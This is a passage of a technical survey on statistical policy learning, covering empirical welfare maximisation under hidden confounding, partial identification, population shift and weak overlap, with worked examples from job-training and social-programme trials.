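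The EWM search still works when each treatment effect is known only to lie within a range. Suppose the effect for people like person $i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and can vary within that range independently of other people's effects. Not treating them loses at most $\max(b_i,0)$, and treating them loses at most $\max(-a_i,0)$. If each person's score is the first of these losses minus the second, the policy with the highest total score over the people it treats has the smallest worst-case regret relative to the first best.

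Even when a perfect lottery assigns treatment, the data may only narrow welfare to a range. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* considers a planner who values a treatment by the share of people it makes strictly better off. If 70% succeed with treatment and 50% without, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, because nobody sees both outcomes for one person. The minimax-regret rule treats if the midpoint, 35%, exceeds a threshold set by the planner's utilities. The threshold is 50% if the loss from treating someone who doesn't benefit equals the gain from treating someone who does, and 25% if the loss is a third of the gain.

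### A limit on hidden bias

The range narrows if the agency can limit how strongly unrecorded factors influenced treatment. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, does this with one number. Let $e(x)$ be the recorded propensity score and $e(x,u)$ the true one, which also depends on unrecorded factors $u$. For some $L \ge 1$, the model assumes

$$
\frac1L \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \;\le\; L .
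$$

At $L = 1$ there is no hidden bias. At $L = 2$, unrecorded factors can at most double or halve someone's odds of treatment. In the caseworker example the recorded odds are 1 and the true odds are 4 for motivated applicants, so $L$ has to be at least 4.

The model limits welfare by limiting how many untreated people each treated person can represent. In the group in which one tenth got the treatment, that number is nine if there is no hidden bias. At $L = 2$ it can be anything from 4.5 to 18, as long as it averages nine. In the worst case, the treated people who did worst represent the most untreated people. If outcomes are successes and failures, and 30% of the treated failed, then up to 60% of the untreated could have failed had they been treated. Average welfare under treatment is then at least $0.07 + 0.9\times0.4 = 0.43$. The same reasoning gives the other figures.

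| Limit $L$ | Range of the effect | Worst-case welfare, treating everyone | Worst-case welfare, treating nobody | Share treated to minimise worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.048 to 0.307 | 0.565 | 0.483 | 100% |
| 2 | −0.095 to 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.475 | 79% |
| None | −0.480 to 0.520 | 0.070 | 0.450 | 52% |

The effect is certainly positive as long as $L$ is below 5/3, the ratio of the two failure rates, 0.5 and 0.3. An agency can therefore ask caseworkers whether anything they left out of the files could have changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 5/3. That question is easier to discuss than whether unconfoundedness holds.

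### Improving on current practice

Kallus and Zhou compare each policy with a baseline $G_0$, such as current practice, and solve

$$
\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\;\min_{\text{populations allowed by } L}\big\{W(G)-W(G_0)\big\}.
$$

The baseline matters only when there is hidden bias, because otherwise it subtracts the same amount from every policy. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, show that, if the agency can choose any policy, the best one treats people whose range of possible effects is entirely positive, leaves out those whose range is entirely negative, and keeps the baseline decision for everyone else. At $L = 2$ in the example, an agency that treats nobody would continue to do so, as would one that treats everybody.

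Kallus and Zhou prove that, if $L$ is large enough, their policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the sample grows. But the range of average outcomes they allow is wider than it needs to be. Suppose two equally large groups each had a recorded propensity of 1/2, and treated people earned 4 thousand dollars in one group and 10 thousand in the other, with no variation within groups. At $L = 2$, each treated person's weight lies between 1.5 and 3. Kallus and Zhou balance the weights only over the whole sample, so the lowest average they allow is $(3\times4+1.5\times10)/4.5 = 6$ thousand dollars. But the group sizes are known from the data, so the weights must average 2 in each group, and the average is exactly 7 thousand dollars.

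Two methods from 2025 use the narrowest valid range. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a formula for the worst case, which removes the need to search for the most damaging weights for each policy. Their estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples and works for any number of treatments. Jin and colleagues (first version 2025) combine similar formulas with doubly robust scores and cross-fitting. Their method requires estimates of the propensity score, a quantile of the outcomes and the average outcome beyond that quantile, each with an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Kallus and Zhou's bound reaches the $1/\sqrt n$ rate only if the propensity estimate also converges at that rate, which normally requires knowing the right formula for the propensity score.

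Jin and colleagues define regret by worst-case welfare, $W_L(G)$, instead of actual welfare, and prove that

$$
\max_{G\in\mathcal G} W_L(G) - E\big[W_L(\hat G)\big] = O\big(\sqrt{v/n}\big).
$$

A policy with little regret in this sense can still be far from the best policy in the actual population. But if the agency has chosen a large enough $L$, actual welfare is at least $W_L(\hat G)$, which the bound implies is close to the highest level that any policy in the class can guarantee.

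### Simulations and the choice of the limit

Jin and colleagues simulated 2,000 people in a population where hidden bias makes the treatment look better than it is, with a true $L$ of about 4.5. By their formula for the effect, 59% of people gain from treatment. Treating everyone raises the average outcome by 0.10, and the best possible policy raises it by 0.23. Athey and Wager's method, which assumes no hidden bias, treated 95% of people. Maximising worst-case improvement over treating nobody gave the highest actual welfare with $L$ set to about 2.7, well below its true value. This makes sense because the simulated population was not the worst one the model allows. When $L$ was set above its true value, maximising worst-case welfare did better. Kallus and Zhou's method treated very few people once $L$ was moderately large.

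Analysts cannot estimate $L$ from the data, so they look for a reference point. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, Jin and colleagues left out each recorded characteristic in turn and measured how much the estimated odds of enrolment changed. Leaving out family income changed the odds most, by a factor of 3.6. The policy learned without allowing for hidden bias sent no child to Head Start. The policy learned at $L = 3.6$ sent disadvantaged children there and most others to no preschool. This way of choosing $L$ assumes that no hidden characteristic affects enrolment more than the strongest recorded one.

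For the JTPA study, Jin and colleagues used actual enrolment as the treatment. The lottery had decided only who could enrol, and about 65% of those with access did. They chose $L$ so that, for 80% of people, the worst case was at least as pessimistic as one derived from the lottery. This gave $L = 2.5$ for worst-case improvement and $L = 4.5$ for worst-case welfare. But the improvement policy would train almost nobody from $L = 1.5$ upwards, and the welfare policy would train only about 5% of people from $L = 2.5$. They therefore concentrated on the welfare policy at $L = 2$, which would train people with at least 10.5 years of education and past earnings below \$35,144.

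Their calibration leads to policies that train almost no one, although the experiment showed that access to training raised average earnings by more than it cost. They criticise a minimax-regret policy based on the lottery because it trains 96% of people, which they consider too many to guide targeting, but that policy fits the experiment much better.

Besides training everyone or nobody, the planner can let people choose as before. The records give the exact welfare of this option, whatever the hidden bias. In the earlier example it is $0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.5 = 0.52$. At $L = 2$ this is higher than the 0.430 and 0.475 guaranteed by the other two options, so a planner who maximises worst-case welfare would let people choose. At $L = 1.5$, training everyone is better because it guarantees 0.565.

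### Policies for people who comply

An offer changes enrolment only for compliers, who enrol if they get the offer and not otherwise. Even when a lottery assigns the offers, analysts can't identify the compliers, because the winners who enrolled include people who would have enrolled anyway. Analysts often assume that, given the recorded characteristics, compliers have the same average outcomes as the others in their observed group. Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, replace this assumption with a limit $L$ on how far a person's outcome can change their odds of being a complier.

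The range stays informative even without a limit, because the share of compliers in each observed group can be calculated from the lottery. If 80% of the winners who enrolled are compliers, their average outcome is at least the average of the lowest 80% of outcomes in that group.

In 500 simulated datasets of 2,000 people with $L = 5$, the best linear policy had a worst-case value of 2.884. Three methods that maximise an estimate of the worst case had average regrets of 0.017, 0.031 and 0.036. The rule that assumes compliers are like the others had an average regret of 0.084, so it still reached 97% of the best value. When the model for the average outcomes was wrong, the regret of the regression-based method rose from 0.017 to 0.105, while that of the doubly robust method stayed low, at 0.033. The comparison favours the three worst-case methods because it uses the criterion they are designed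 to maximise.

Park and colleagues then applied the method to mental health in the Oregon Medicaid lottery, whose data Sun also used. If compliers resemble the others, the estimated effect of the opportunity to apply is 0.29 points on the health scale, with a standard error of 0.32. At $L = 1.1$ the range is already −0.36 to 0.96. Yet the learned policies offer access to more people as $L$ grows, and typically to everyone at $L = 3$. Compliers make up about 89% of the winners who enrolled but only 27% of the losers who did not, so outcomes without the offer are less certain and their worst case is lower. The recommendation for universal access therefore comes largely from uncertainty about the alternative.

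### Instruments and the people at the margin

Athey and Wager handle hidden confounding with an instrument, but assume the same average effect for everyone with the same characteristics. Sasaki and Ura (2020), in *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects*, drop that assumption. In their model, each person has a resistance $U$ to treatment, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enrols if the probability of enrolment that the instrument produces is at least $U$. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people with a given resistance:

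$$
\text{MTE}(u,x) = E[Y_1-Y_0 \mid U=u, X=x], \qquad \tau(x)=\int_0^1 \text{MTE}(u,x)\,du .
$$

Raising enrolment slightly from $u$ adds only people with resistance $u$, so the marginal effect is the slope of average outcomes with respect to the enrolment probability. Suppose average earnings are $10+4u-2u^2$ thousand dollars when a share $u$ enrols. The marginal effect is then $4-4u$, which averages 2 over everyone. An offer that raises enrolment from 20% to 60% gives an instrumental estimate of 2.4, because the people it brings in have lower resistance than average. If training costs 2.2 per person, a planner relying on this estimate would train everyone and lose 0.2 per person compared with training no one.

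EWM has the usual $\sqrt{v/n}$ bound if the marginal effects are known. If they must be estimated, regret falls at the slower of $1/\sqrt n$ and the rate at which the estimates of $\tau$ improve. Finding the average over everyone is a larger difficulty, because it requires an instrument that moves enrolment from 0% to 100%, or a formula for extrapolating. Sasaki and Ura illustrate the method with a polynomial in the enrolment probability.

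*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* applies the same approach to data on living near a college. In these data, a risk-averse planner admits noticeably different people, giving more places to those with low expected welfare. There was no such change in the JTPA data.

A lottery for places moves enrolment between only two levels, so without further assumptions it identifies a range of possible average effects for each kind of person. d'Adamo's *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) presents a method for learning policies from such ranges, and is the source of the rule that assigns training to 96% of the JTPA sample.

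### When exact rules randomise

The example with 52% ignored sampling error. Stoye's 2012 paper includes it, for an experiment whose result may not carry over exactly. Let $\hat\mu$ be an estimate with standard error $\sigma$, and suppose that the effect in the agency's own population may differ from the effect in the experiment, $\mu$, by up to $k$. If a rule treats a share $g(\mu)$ of people on average, its largest possible regret is

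$$
\max\big\{(k+\mu)\,(1-g(\mu)),\;\; (k-\mu)\,g(\mu)\big\}.
$$

At $\mu = 0$ the best share is one half, with a regret of $k/2$. To keep regret from exceeding $k/2$ nearby, $g$ must rise through zero with a slope of exactly $1/(2k)$. The sign rule has a slope of $0.4/\sigma$. If $k$ is large compared with $\sigma$, this is too steep: just below zero, the rule refuses most of the time although the effect could be almost $k$. Randomising flattens the slope. The minimax-regret rule is therefore the sign rule if $k \le 1.25\,\sigma$, and otherwise treats a share

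$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi-\sigma^2}}\right).
$$

In the JTPA study the estimated net gain was \$383 with a standard error of \$329, so the rule switches from training everyone to training only a fraction at $k = \$412$. An agency in another region that expects a difference of at most \$300 should train everyone. If the difference could be \$1,000, it should train 70% and accept a worst-case regret of \$500, which a larger trial would not reduce. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) describes the same comparison between $k$, which measures the identification problem, and $\sigma$, which measures the sampling problem.

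In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2021) finds the exact rule for a much larger set of problems with normally distributed errors. One is whether to move an eligibility cutoff, and Yata applies the rule to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. Villages just outside the old cutoff resemble those just inside, but the evidence weakens with distance. If average outcomes can change by at most some amount per unit of distance, that amount times the distance acts like $k$. The rule then gives a plain yes or no for a small move of the cutoff and randomises for a large one.

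*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, when the range is wide relative to the sampling error, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret, and that these rules can lead to very different decisions. Suppose $k$ is \$1,000, and the gain in the experiment is known from unlimited data to be \$1,200. The agency's own gain is then at least \$200, so it should train everyone. Manski's fraction rule does so, while Stoye's formula leaves 7% untrained, yet both have a worst-case regret of \$500. An agency should therefore check what a minimax-regret rule does in easy cases before adopting it.

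Exact solutions are often hard to compute. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) derive approximate ones in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* by letting the sampling error and the width of the range shrink together, much as Hirano and Porter let the effect shrink with the sampling error. Jin and colleagues describe the approach of Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2026) as a combination of minimax criteria and quasi-Bayesian methods.

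### When the population changes

An agency may also apply a policy to people who differ from those in the sample. If only the mix of people differs and the agency knows the new mix, it can reweight. Let $\rho(x)$ be the share of people with characteristics $x$ in the new population divided by their share in the sample. The gain from a policy in the new population is

$$
E\big[\rho(X)\,\tau(X)\,1\{X\in G\}\big],
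$$

so the analyst multiplies each person's score by $\rho(X_i)$ and runs EWM as before. In the example with three equally common groups, training changed earnings by +3, −4 and +2 thousand dollars, and the best ceiling trained only the first group. If the new population has 20% in each of the first two groups and 60% in the third, training the first group alone gains 0.6 thousand dollars per person and training everybody gains 1.0, so the ceiling should go. The weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8, and the regret bound grows by at most the largest of them. No weight can help if the new population includes people of a kind that the sample lacks.

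If the new mix is unknown, a robust method maximises welfare under the worst mix within some distance of the sample. Mandal measures a policy by $A(G)$, its gain over assigning people by coin toss, counted twice. Suppose the distance is the average squared deviation of the weights $\rho(X)$ from 1, and is at most $r$. For small $r$, the worst-case value is

$$
A(G) - \sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{E[\tau(X)^2]-A(G)^2},
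$$

that is, the mean minus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. Because $E[\tau(X)^2]$ is the same for every policy, the worst-case value rises with $A(G)$ among policies that beat a coin toss. The robust method and ordinary EWM then have the same target.

In Mandal's semi-synthetic experiments, based on the GAIN data with different counties for learning and testing, robust methods improved on EWM. By this calculation, any such improvement must come from larger shifts, other distances or the robust regressions behind the scores. Mandal also treats the case where the proportions of $k$ known groups are unknown, and gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$ when the estimated scores are accurate enough.

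Outcomes may shift too, for example because wages are lower in the new region. Adjaho and Christensen (2022) studied such shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which measures the smallest average change in people's outcomes that turns one population into another. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the mix of people stays the same, a policy's welfare can fall by at most $\varepsilon$, which happens when everyone's outcome under the policy drops by $\varepsilon$. Worst-case welfare is therefore $W(G) - \varepsilon$ for every policy that doesn't randomise, so the ranking of these policies doesn't change and the best policy for the sample is also the robust one.

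The result depends on the criterion. Treating nobody has zero gain over itself in any population, but any other policy's worst-case gain is $\varepsilon$ below its gain in the sample. A planner who maximises worst-case improvement over treating nobody would therefore adopt a policy only if its gain in the sample exceeds $\varepsilon$. The result also fails when characteristics can shift along with outcomes. Suppose the eligibility ceiling is 5,000 dollars of past earnings and many people who benefit greatly from training earned 4,900. A rise of 101 dollars in their past earnings would make them ineligible. A robust planner would then move the ceiling away from their earnings level, even if that somewhat reduced welfare in the original population.

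## Weak overlap and over-optimistic estimates, since 2021

EWM ranks policies by estimated welfare without accounting for how precise each estimate is. If few people in the data received the treatments that a policy recommends, its estimated welfare can be far too high or too low, so EWM can choose a bad policy over a good one because it overestimated the bad policy's welfare. This can happen even when a lottery assigned treatment, the agency knows every treatment probability and the population never changes.

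### Winning by luck

Suppose an agency must offer one of two courses to everybody. In its records, a lottery assigned 9,900 people to course A and 100 to course B, and later earnings have a standard deviation of \$10,000. The standard error of average earnings is then about \$100 for A and \$1,000 for B. If the courses are equally good, each has an even chance of showing the higher average. The higher average overstates the course's welfare by an expected \$8 when it belongs to A and \$794 when it belongs to B, or \$401 overall.

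That error causes no regret if the courses are equally good. But if B is \$500 worse, it is still chosen in 31% of samples, and the expected regret is \$155 per person. If the lottery had given each course to 5,000 people, the expected regret would have been about \$3.

The same problem explains why Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound depends on the overlap constant $\kappa$. Their proof adds the estimation error of the best policy to that of the chosen one. The best policy is the same in every sample, so its error is ordinary sampling error and depends only on how often its own treatments appear in the data. The chosen policy could be any in the class, and the search tends to pick policies with large positive errors, so the proof has to allow for the worst estimate in the class, which comes from the treatment that people received least often. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the factor $1/\kappa$ is 100.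 The large-sample version has $1/\sqrt\kappa = 10$, which is the ratio of the two standard errors. These factors apply even if the best policy is A, about which the agency has excellent data.

### Subtracting a penalty for each policy

Around 2020, researchers in reinforcement learning began to tackle this problem with a principle they called pessimism, which means choosing options whose value is high even after an allowance for error. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applied it to policy classes of the kind used in EWM. Its rule chooses the policy that maximises $W_n(G) - R(G)$, where $W_n(G)$ is the estimated welfare and $R(G)$ is a penalty that is larger for policies with less data.

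The argument needs one condition, that every policy's estimate is within $R(G)$ of its true welfare. If this holds, then

$$
W(\hat G) \;\ge\; W_n(\hat G) - R(\hat G) \;\ge\; W_n(G^*) - R(G^*) \;\ge\; W(G^*) - 2R(G^*) .
$$

The first and last steps use the condition, and the middle one holds because $\hat G$ has the highest penalised estimate. Regret is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best policy, however poor the data on the other policies.

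Suppose the penalty is two standard errors, which is \$200 for course A and \$2,000 for course B. Both estimates fall within these limits of their true values in about 91% of samples. In those samples, if A is the better course, the pessimistic rule loses at most \$400 and EWM at most \$2,200. If B is better, the pessimistic rule loses at most \$4,000 and EWM still at most \$2,200.

The last two steps also work with any other policy in place of $G^*$. If B is better by only \$100, the pessimistic rule loses at most that \$100 plus the \$400 for A, so the data need only cover some policy that is nearly the best.

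### An inequality for very large weights

A penalty that is valid for every policy at once is hard to find when some propensities are tiny. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest value one person's contribution can take. An empirical Bernstein inequality depends mostly on the sample variance, which is usually much smaller than that value, but it keeps a remainder proportional to that value divided by $n$. With 10,000 records and a propensity of one in 10,000, the remainder is as large as the outcomes. Swaminathan and Joachims, whose variance penalty was an early form of this idea, capped the weights to avoid the problem, but capping biases the estimates.

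Jin and colleagues generalise the inequality to weights of any size by dividing each policy's error by a measure of its own noise. This helps because, when the contributions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are given random signs, as in the proof of the EWM bound, their sum exceeds $t\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. This holds for contributions of any size, because a huge contribution that raises the sum also raises the threshold.

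For outcomes between 0 and 1, the penalty is $R(G) = \beta V(G)$. Let $p_i(G)$ be the probability with which the experiment assigned person $i$ the treatment that $G$ recommends. Then $V(G)$ is the largest of

$$
\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i\,\text{matching}\,G}\frac{1}{p_i(G)^2}\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{p_i(G)}\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{p_i(G)^3}\Big)^{1/4},
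$$

where the first sum covers the people who actually received the recommended treatment. The first two terms approximate the standard deviation of the estimate, and the third allows for error in the first. With 10,000 records, $V$ is about 0.014 for a policy whose treatments all had a probability of one half, and about 0.1 if the probability was one in a hundred.

The multiplier $\beta$ is at least

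$$
10\sqrt{2\big(N\ln(nK^2)+\ln(16/\delta)\big)},
$$

where $N$ is the Natarajan dimension (the VC dimension when there are two treatments), $K$ is the number of treatments and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the best policy's treatments had a probability of at least $C_*$ for everyone, regret is at most of order

$$
\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(nK^2)}{C_*\,n}} .
$$

Every procedure has a worst-case regret of at least $0.12\sqrt{N/(C_* n)}$ over such populations, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor. The upper bound improves on EWM's guarantee whenever the best policy has better overlap than the worst-covered policy.

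The constants are too large for direct use. With a Natarajan dimension of 3, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 87. Even if the best policy's treatments each had a probability of one half, the bound would exceed the whole range of outcomes until the sample reached about 70,000. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instead tried values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 15, which are too small for the theorem to cover, and they propose choosing one by cross-validation.

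The theory also assumes that the agency knows each person's exact probability of receiving each treatment. An agency can record these probabilities when a lottery or bandit algorithm assigns treatment, but caseworkers don't record them. Jin and colleagues leave estimated probabilities as an open problem, because the treatments that most need a penalty are those whose probabilities are hardest to estimate. If a policy recommends a treatment to anyone in the sample who had no chance of receiving it, the method sets that policy's estimate to minus infinity.

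### Data from adaptive experiments

A bandit algorithm gradually stops assigning treatments that seem to work badly, so its data have poor overlap by design. The observations also aren't independent, since early outcomes affect later assignments. Earlier guarantees for choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare from such data required every treatment's probability to stay above a known lower bound.

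Jin and colleagues require a lower bound only on the probability of the treatments that the best policy would assign. If that probability falls no faster than $t^{-\gamma}$, where $t$ counts the people treated so far, the regret of their pessimistic method falls like $n^{-(1-\gamma)/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, and no method has a better rate. Suppose the algorithm assigning treatments keeps using the best policy's treatments at a steady rate but uses the others with probability declining like $t^{-1/2}$. The regret guarantee for choosing the policy with the highest estimate then falls like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many people. The pessimistic guarantee falls like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

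In one of their simulations, 90% of observations received the best of five treatments and 1% received the second best. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate often missed the best one, and the pessimistic rule's penalty largely prevented this. In another, 10% received the best treatment and 80% the second best. The pessimistic rule also missed the best treatment but reliably chose the second best, whose value was nearly as high. When all five treatments were equally common, the two rules performed alike. In a larger simulation with ten treatments and decision trees, both rules learned poor policies if the good treatments were rare in the data, and in one design a large penalty did more harm than good.

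### Extensions in 2026

Pessimism also works for goals other than the average outcome. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy. Their method covers any criterion that changes little when the distribution changes little, such as the average outcome of a worst-off share of the population. It requires overlap only for the best policy, and regret falls like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The regret bound for the average outcome of the worst-off quarter is four times the bound for the overall average.

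They also avoid the estimate of minus infinity. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and for 2% of people a policy recommends a treatment that nobody like them could have received. Wan and colleagues can count those people as having the worst possible outcome, 0. If the estimated average for the other 98% is 0.80, the policy's estimate is 0.784 before the penalty. The method can therefore compare policies even when none has full overlap.

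*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines pessimism with robustness to a changed population. It allows both the mix of people and their outcomes to shift by a limited amount. The method doesn't need the treatment probabilities, because it sorts people into a finite number of groups and counts the records for each group and treatment. With four groups, two treatments and 95% confidence, the pessimism penalty is about 3% of the range of outcomes for a group and treatment with 10,000 records, and about 30% for one with 100 records. The regret bound depends on how well the data cover the best robust policy under the least favourable mix of people, and the paper proves a matching lower bound.

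### When the penalty makes no difference

Luong and colleagues estimate the mix of people, so they subtract a second penalty for errors in that estimate. This penalty is the same for every policy, so it lowers the welfare they can guarantee without changing which policy they choose.

A fair-coin trial comes close to this case. Whatever treatment a policy assigns, each person had a one-half probability of receiving it, so the second term in $V(G)$ is the same for all policies. The first term differs only because some policies happen to match the actual treatment of more people. In the job-training study, where two in three applicants had access, the second term is only $\sqrt2$ times as large for training nobody as for training everybody.

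With two treatments, the penalty can also have no effect on which policy is chosen when overlap is very poor, depending on what the agency measures welfare against. Suppose it uses Athey and Wager's $A(G)$, which is twice the gain over assigning people by coin toss. Among policies whose estimates beat a coin toss, those with higher estimates also have smaller variances, so a lower confidence bound on $A(G)$ ranks them exactly as EWM does. In the example, the estimated gains of A and B over a coin toss are equal and opposite, so the poor data on B give both a standard error of \$502. A penalty on the level of earnings favours A because A's earnings are estimated more precisely, which does not mean A is more likely to be better.

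### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, use ordinary standard errors instead of worst-case formulas. They subtract $q$ standard errors from each policy's estimated welfare and choose the policy with the highest result. The multiplier $q$ is the 95th percentile of the largest standardised error across all policies, so all the lower bounds hold together in 95% of samples. The bound for the chosen policy is therefore valid without a correction for selection.

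For the two courses, $q$ is 1.955. Suppose average earnings in the sample are \$10,000 after A and \$10,800 after B. The lower bounds are \$9,805 for A and \$8,845 for B, so this rule offers A, while EWM offers B.

They prove a regret bound for any penalty of $k$ standard errors. With high probability, regret is at most

$$
s_0\,(q_0 + k) + \bar s\,\max(q-k,\,0),
$$

where $s_0$ is the smallest standard error among the best policies, $\bar s$ is the largest in the set, and $q_0$ is the multiplier for the best policies alone. EWM has $k=0$, so the bound includes $\bar s$. Once $k$ reaches $q$, the second term disappears. The multiplier is far smaller than the $\beta$ of 87, but it relies on the estimates being approximately normal, which is doubtful for a treatment that only a handful of people received.

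Their main application is to the question of how a government should divide a small budget increase between social programmes. They measure welfare as the benefit to recipients per dollar of net public spending, using evidence from 14 randomised trials in the US.

| Recipients | Rule | Allocation | Estimated benefit per dollar | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | EWM | All to wrap-around employment services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
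| Over 25 | Highest lower bound | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, 3% to JTPA training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | EWM | All to Head Start | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Highest lower bound | 51% to Head Start, 49% to a college grant in Wisconsin | 1.64 | 0.76 |

EWM's choice of the wrap-around services in the first row does look reckless, because it accepts nearly three times the standard error for an estimate one cent higher. The wrap-around services have an estimate of 1.39 with a standard error of 1.11, and JTPA training has 1.38 with a standard error of 0.40. But the cautious rule gives JTPA only 3% of the money, although its estimate is 0.22 above Medicaid's, and a planner who cares only about the average benefit might reasonably prefer JTPA. Chernozhukov and colleagues also had to infer the standard errors from published intervals, some of which reflect more than sampling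 error.

A second application uses a field experiment in Kenya on ways of saving for health costs. Assigning one of five treatments to each of four groups, defined by sex and marital status, gives 625 possible policies, and the data cover only 691 people. EWM's policy has estimated health spending of 890 shillings per person, but its lower bound is 100, which is below the 137 for the control policy. The cautious policy has an estimate of 587 and a lower bound of 366.

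To compare the rules, they simulated four populations based on their field experiments. Regret is a percentage of the best policy's welfare.

| Simulated population | Average regret, EWM | Average regret, lower bound | 95th percentile, EWM | 95th percentile, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles shots | 8.0 | 8.9 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Measles shots per dollar | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Savings in Kenya | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
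| Work among rickshaw drivers in India | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The lower-bound rule mostly avoids the worst losses, and loses little or nothing on average. The Kenyan case is the exception, because the best policy there also has the noisiest estimate. However, the simulation probably favours EWM, because it treats the experiment's estimates as the truth, including the 890 shillings that EWM selected for being high.

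### Certified decisions

EWM's regret bound limits the average loss over samples, not the loss from the one recommendation a policy maker receives. Opocher counts 517 policy recommendations in 471 empirical papers published in American Economic Association journals between 2015 and 2025.

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, propose reporting each recommendation with a certificate, which is an upper bound on the loss from following that recommendation. The bound is computed from the data and fails in at most 5% of samples. If the certificate is small, either the recommendation is good or something improbable has happened. The 5% refers to repeated samples, but the certificate itself depends on the data at hand and is large when the sample is noisy.

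The method is to form a 95% confidence set for the unknown quantities and choose the action whose worst loss within that set is smallest. Andrews and Chen prove that, for any other certified recommendation, there is a 95% confidence set with which this method gives a certificate that is no larger, apart from an arbitrarily small amount. That set consists of all the values of the unknown quantities for which the other recommendation's loss is within its certificate.

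EWM also fits the recipe, using a confidence set with the same margin of error for every policy. In the example, that margin is \$1,645, which gives a lower bound of \$9,155 on earnings for course B. With a separate margin for each course, the lower bound for course A is \$9,805.

The recommendation changes if the loss is regret instead of low earnings. The 95% interval for B's advantage over A runs from −\$1,170 to \$2,770, so the regret is at most \$1,170 from offering B and at most \$2,770 from offering A. B has the smaller bound and is also EWM's choice. An agency should offer B if it wants to limit missed gains, and A if it wants to guarantee a level of earnings.

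A certificate also helps someone who has to decide whether to trust the analyst. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a safe default has a known loss of $C$. If the decision maker adopts the recommendation only when its certificate is at most $C$, the loss can exceed $C$ only when the certificate is wrong, which happens in at most a share $\alpha$ of samples. The expected loss is therefore at most

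$$
C + \alpha(1-C).
$$

With $C = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 0.43. Andrews and Chen also apply certificates to a programme that steered American families with housing vouchers towards areas with high economic mobility. Two earlier analyses seemed to disagree about whether the recommended areas were better. Andrews and Chen trace the disagreement to different assumptions about where the families would move.

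### What the learned policy is worth

An agency may want to know how much the best policy would gain before paying to set it up. If exactly one policy is best, the agency can learn a policy and estimate its value on the same data, and in large samples the estimate is approximately normal around the true value. If several policies tie, the estimate behaves like the largest of several noisy numbers, so it tends to be too high. The \$401 overstatement in the example is 0.4 standard errors of the difference between the courses, and a larger sample doesn't change that proportion. Ties are plausible because a treatment may have no effect on some groups. The lower confidence bands in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, which gave the bounds of \$650 to \$783 for job training, allow for such ties.

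Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, handle ties and adaptive data together. They estimate the gain of the best policy in a class over a baseline, such as treating nobody. Their method goes through the records in order. At each step it runs a weighted form of EWM on the people so far, then evaluates the resulting policy on the next person, whose outcome was not used to choose it. This removes the upward bias but leaves a downward bias, because the early policies are worse than the best one.

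The method works only if that downward bias is small compared with the standard error. When treatment probabilities fall no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1, the standard error is of order $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that in any fixed population the expected regret of weighted EWM falls faster than the standard error, which extends Luedtke and Chambaz's result to adaptive data. As with that result, however, at each sample size some population has a regret as large as the standard error. In such a population the estimate would be too low, so the lower end of the confidence interval is more trustworthy than the upper end.

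They reanalysed an adaptive experiment by Caria and colleagues on helping refugees and local people in Jordan find work. The original analysis assumed a single best policy. The new estimates of the gain from tailoring help to the person are generally smaller, but they confirm a gain for Syrian refugees.

### The case for choosing the highest estimate

When overlap is uniform, no method can improve on EWM's worst-case rate, and the pessimistic bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Pessimism helps only in populations where the data cover the best policy much better than some of the others. If people rarely received the treatments that the best policy assigns, the penalty makes that policy less likely to be chosen.

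The table gives the exact value of the largest expected regret over all possible differences between the two courses. The second rule subtracts one standard error from each estimate before comparing them.

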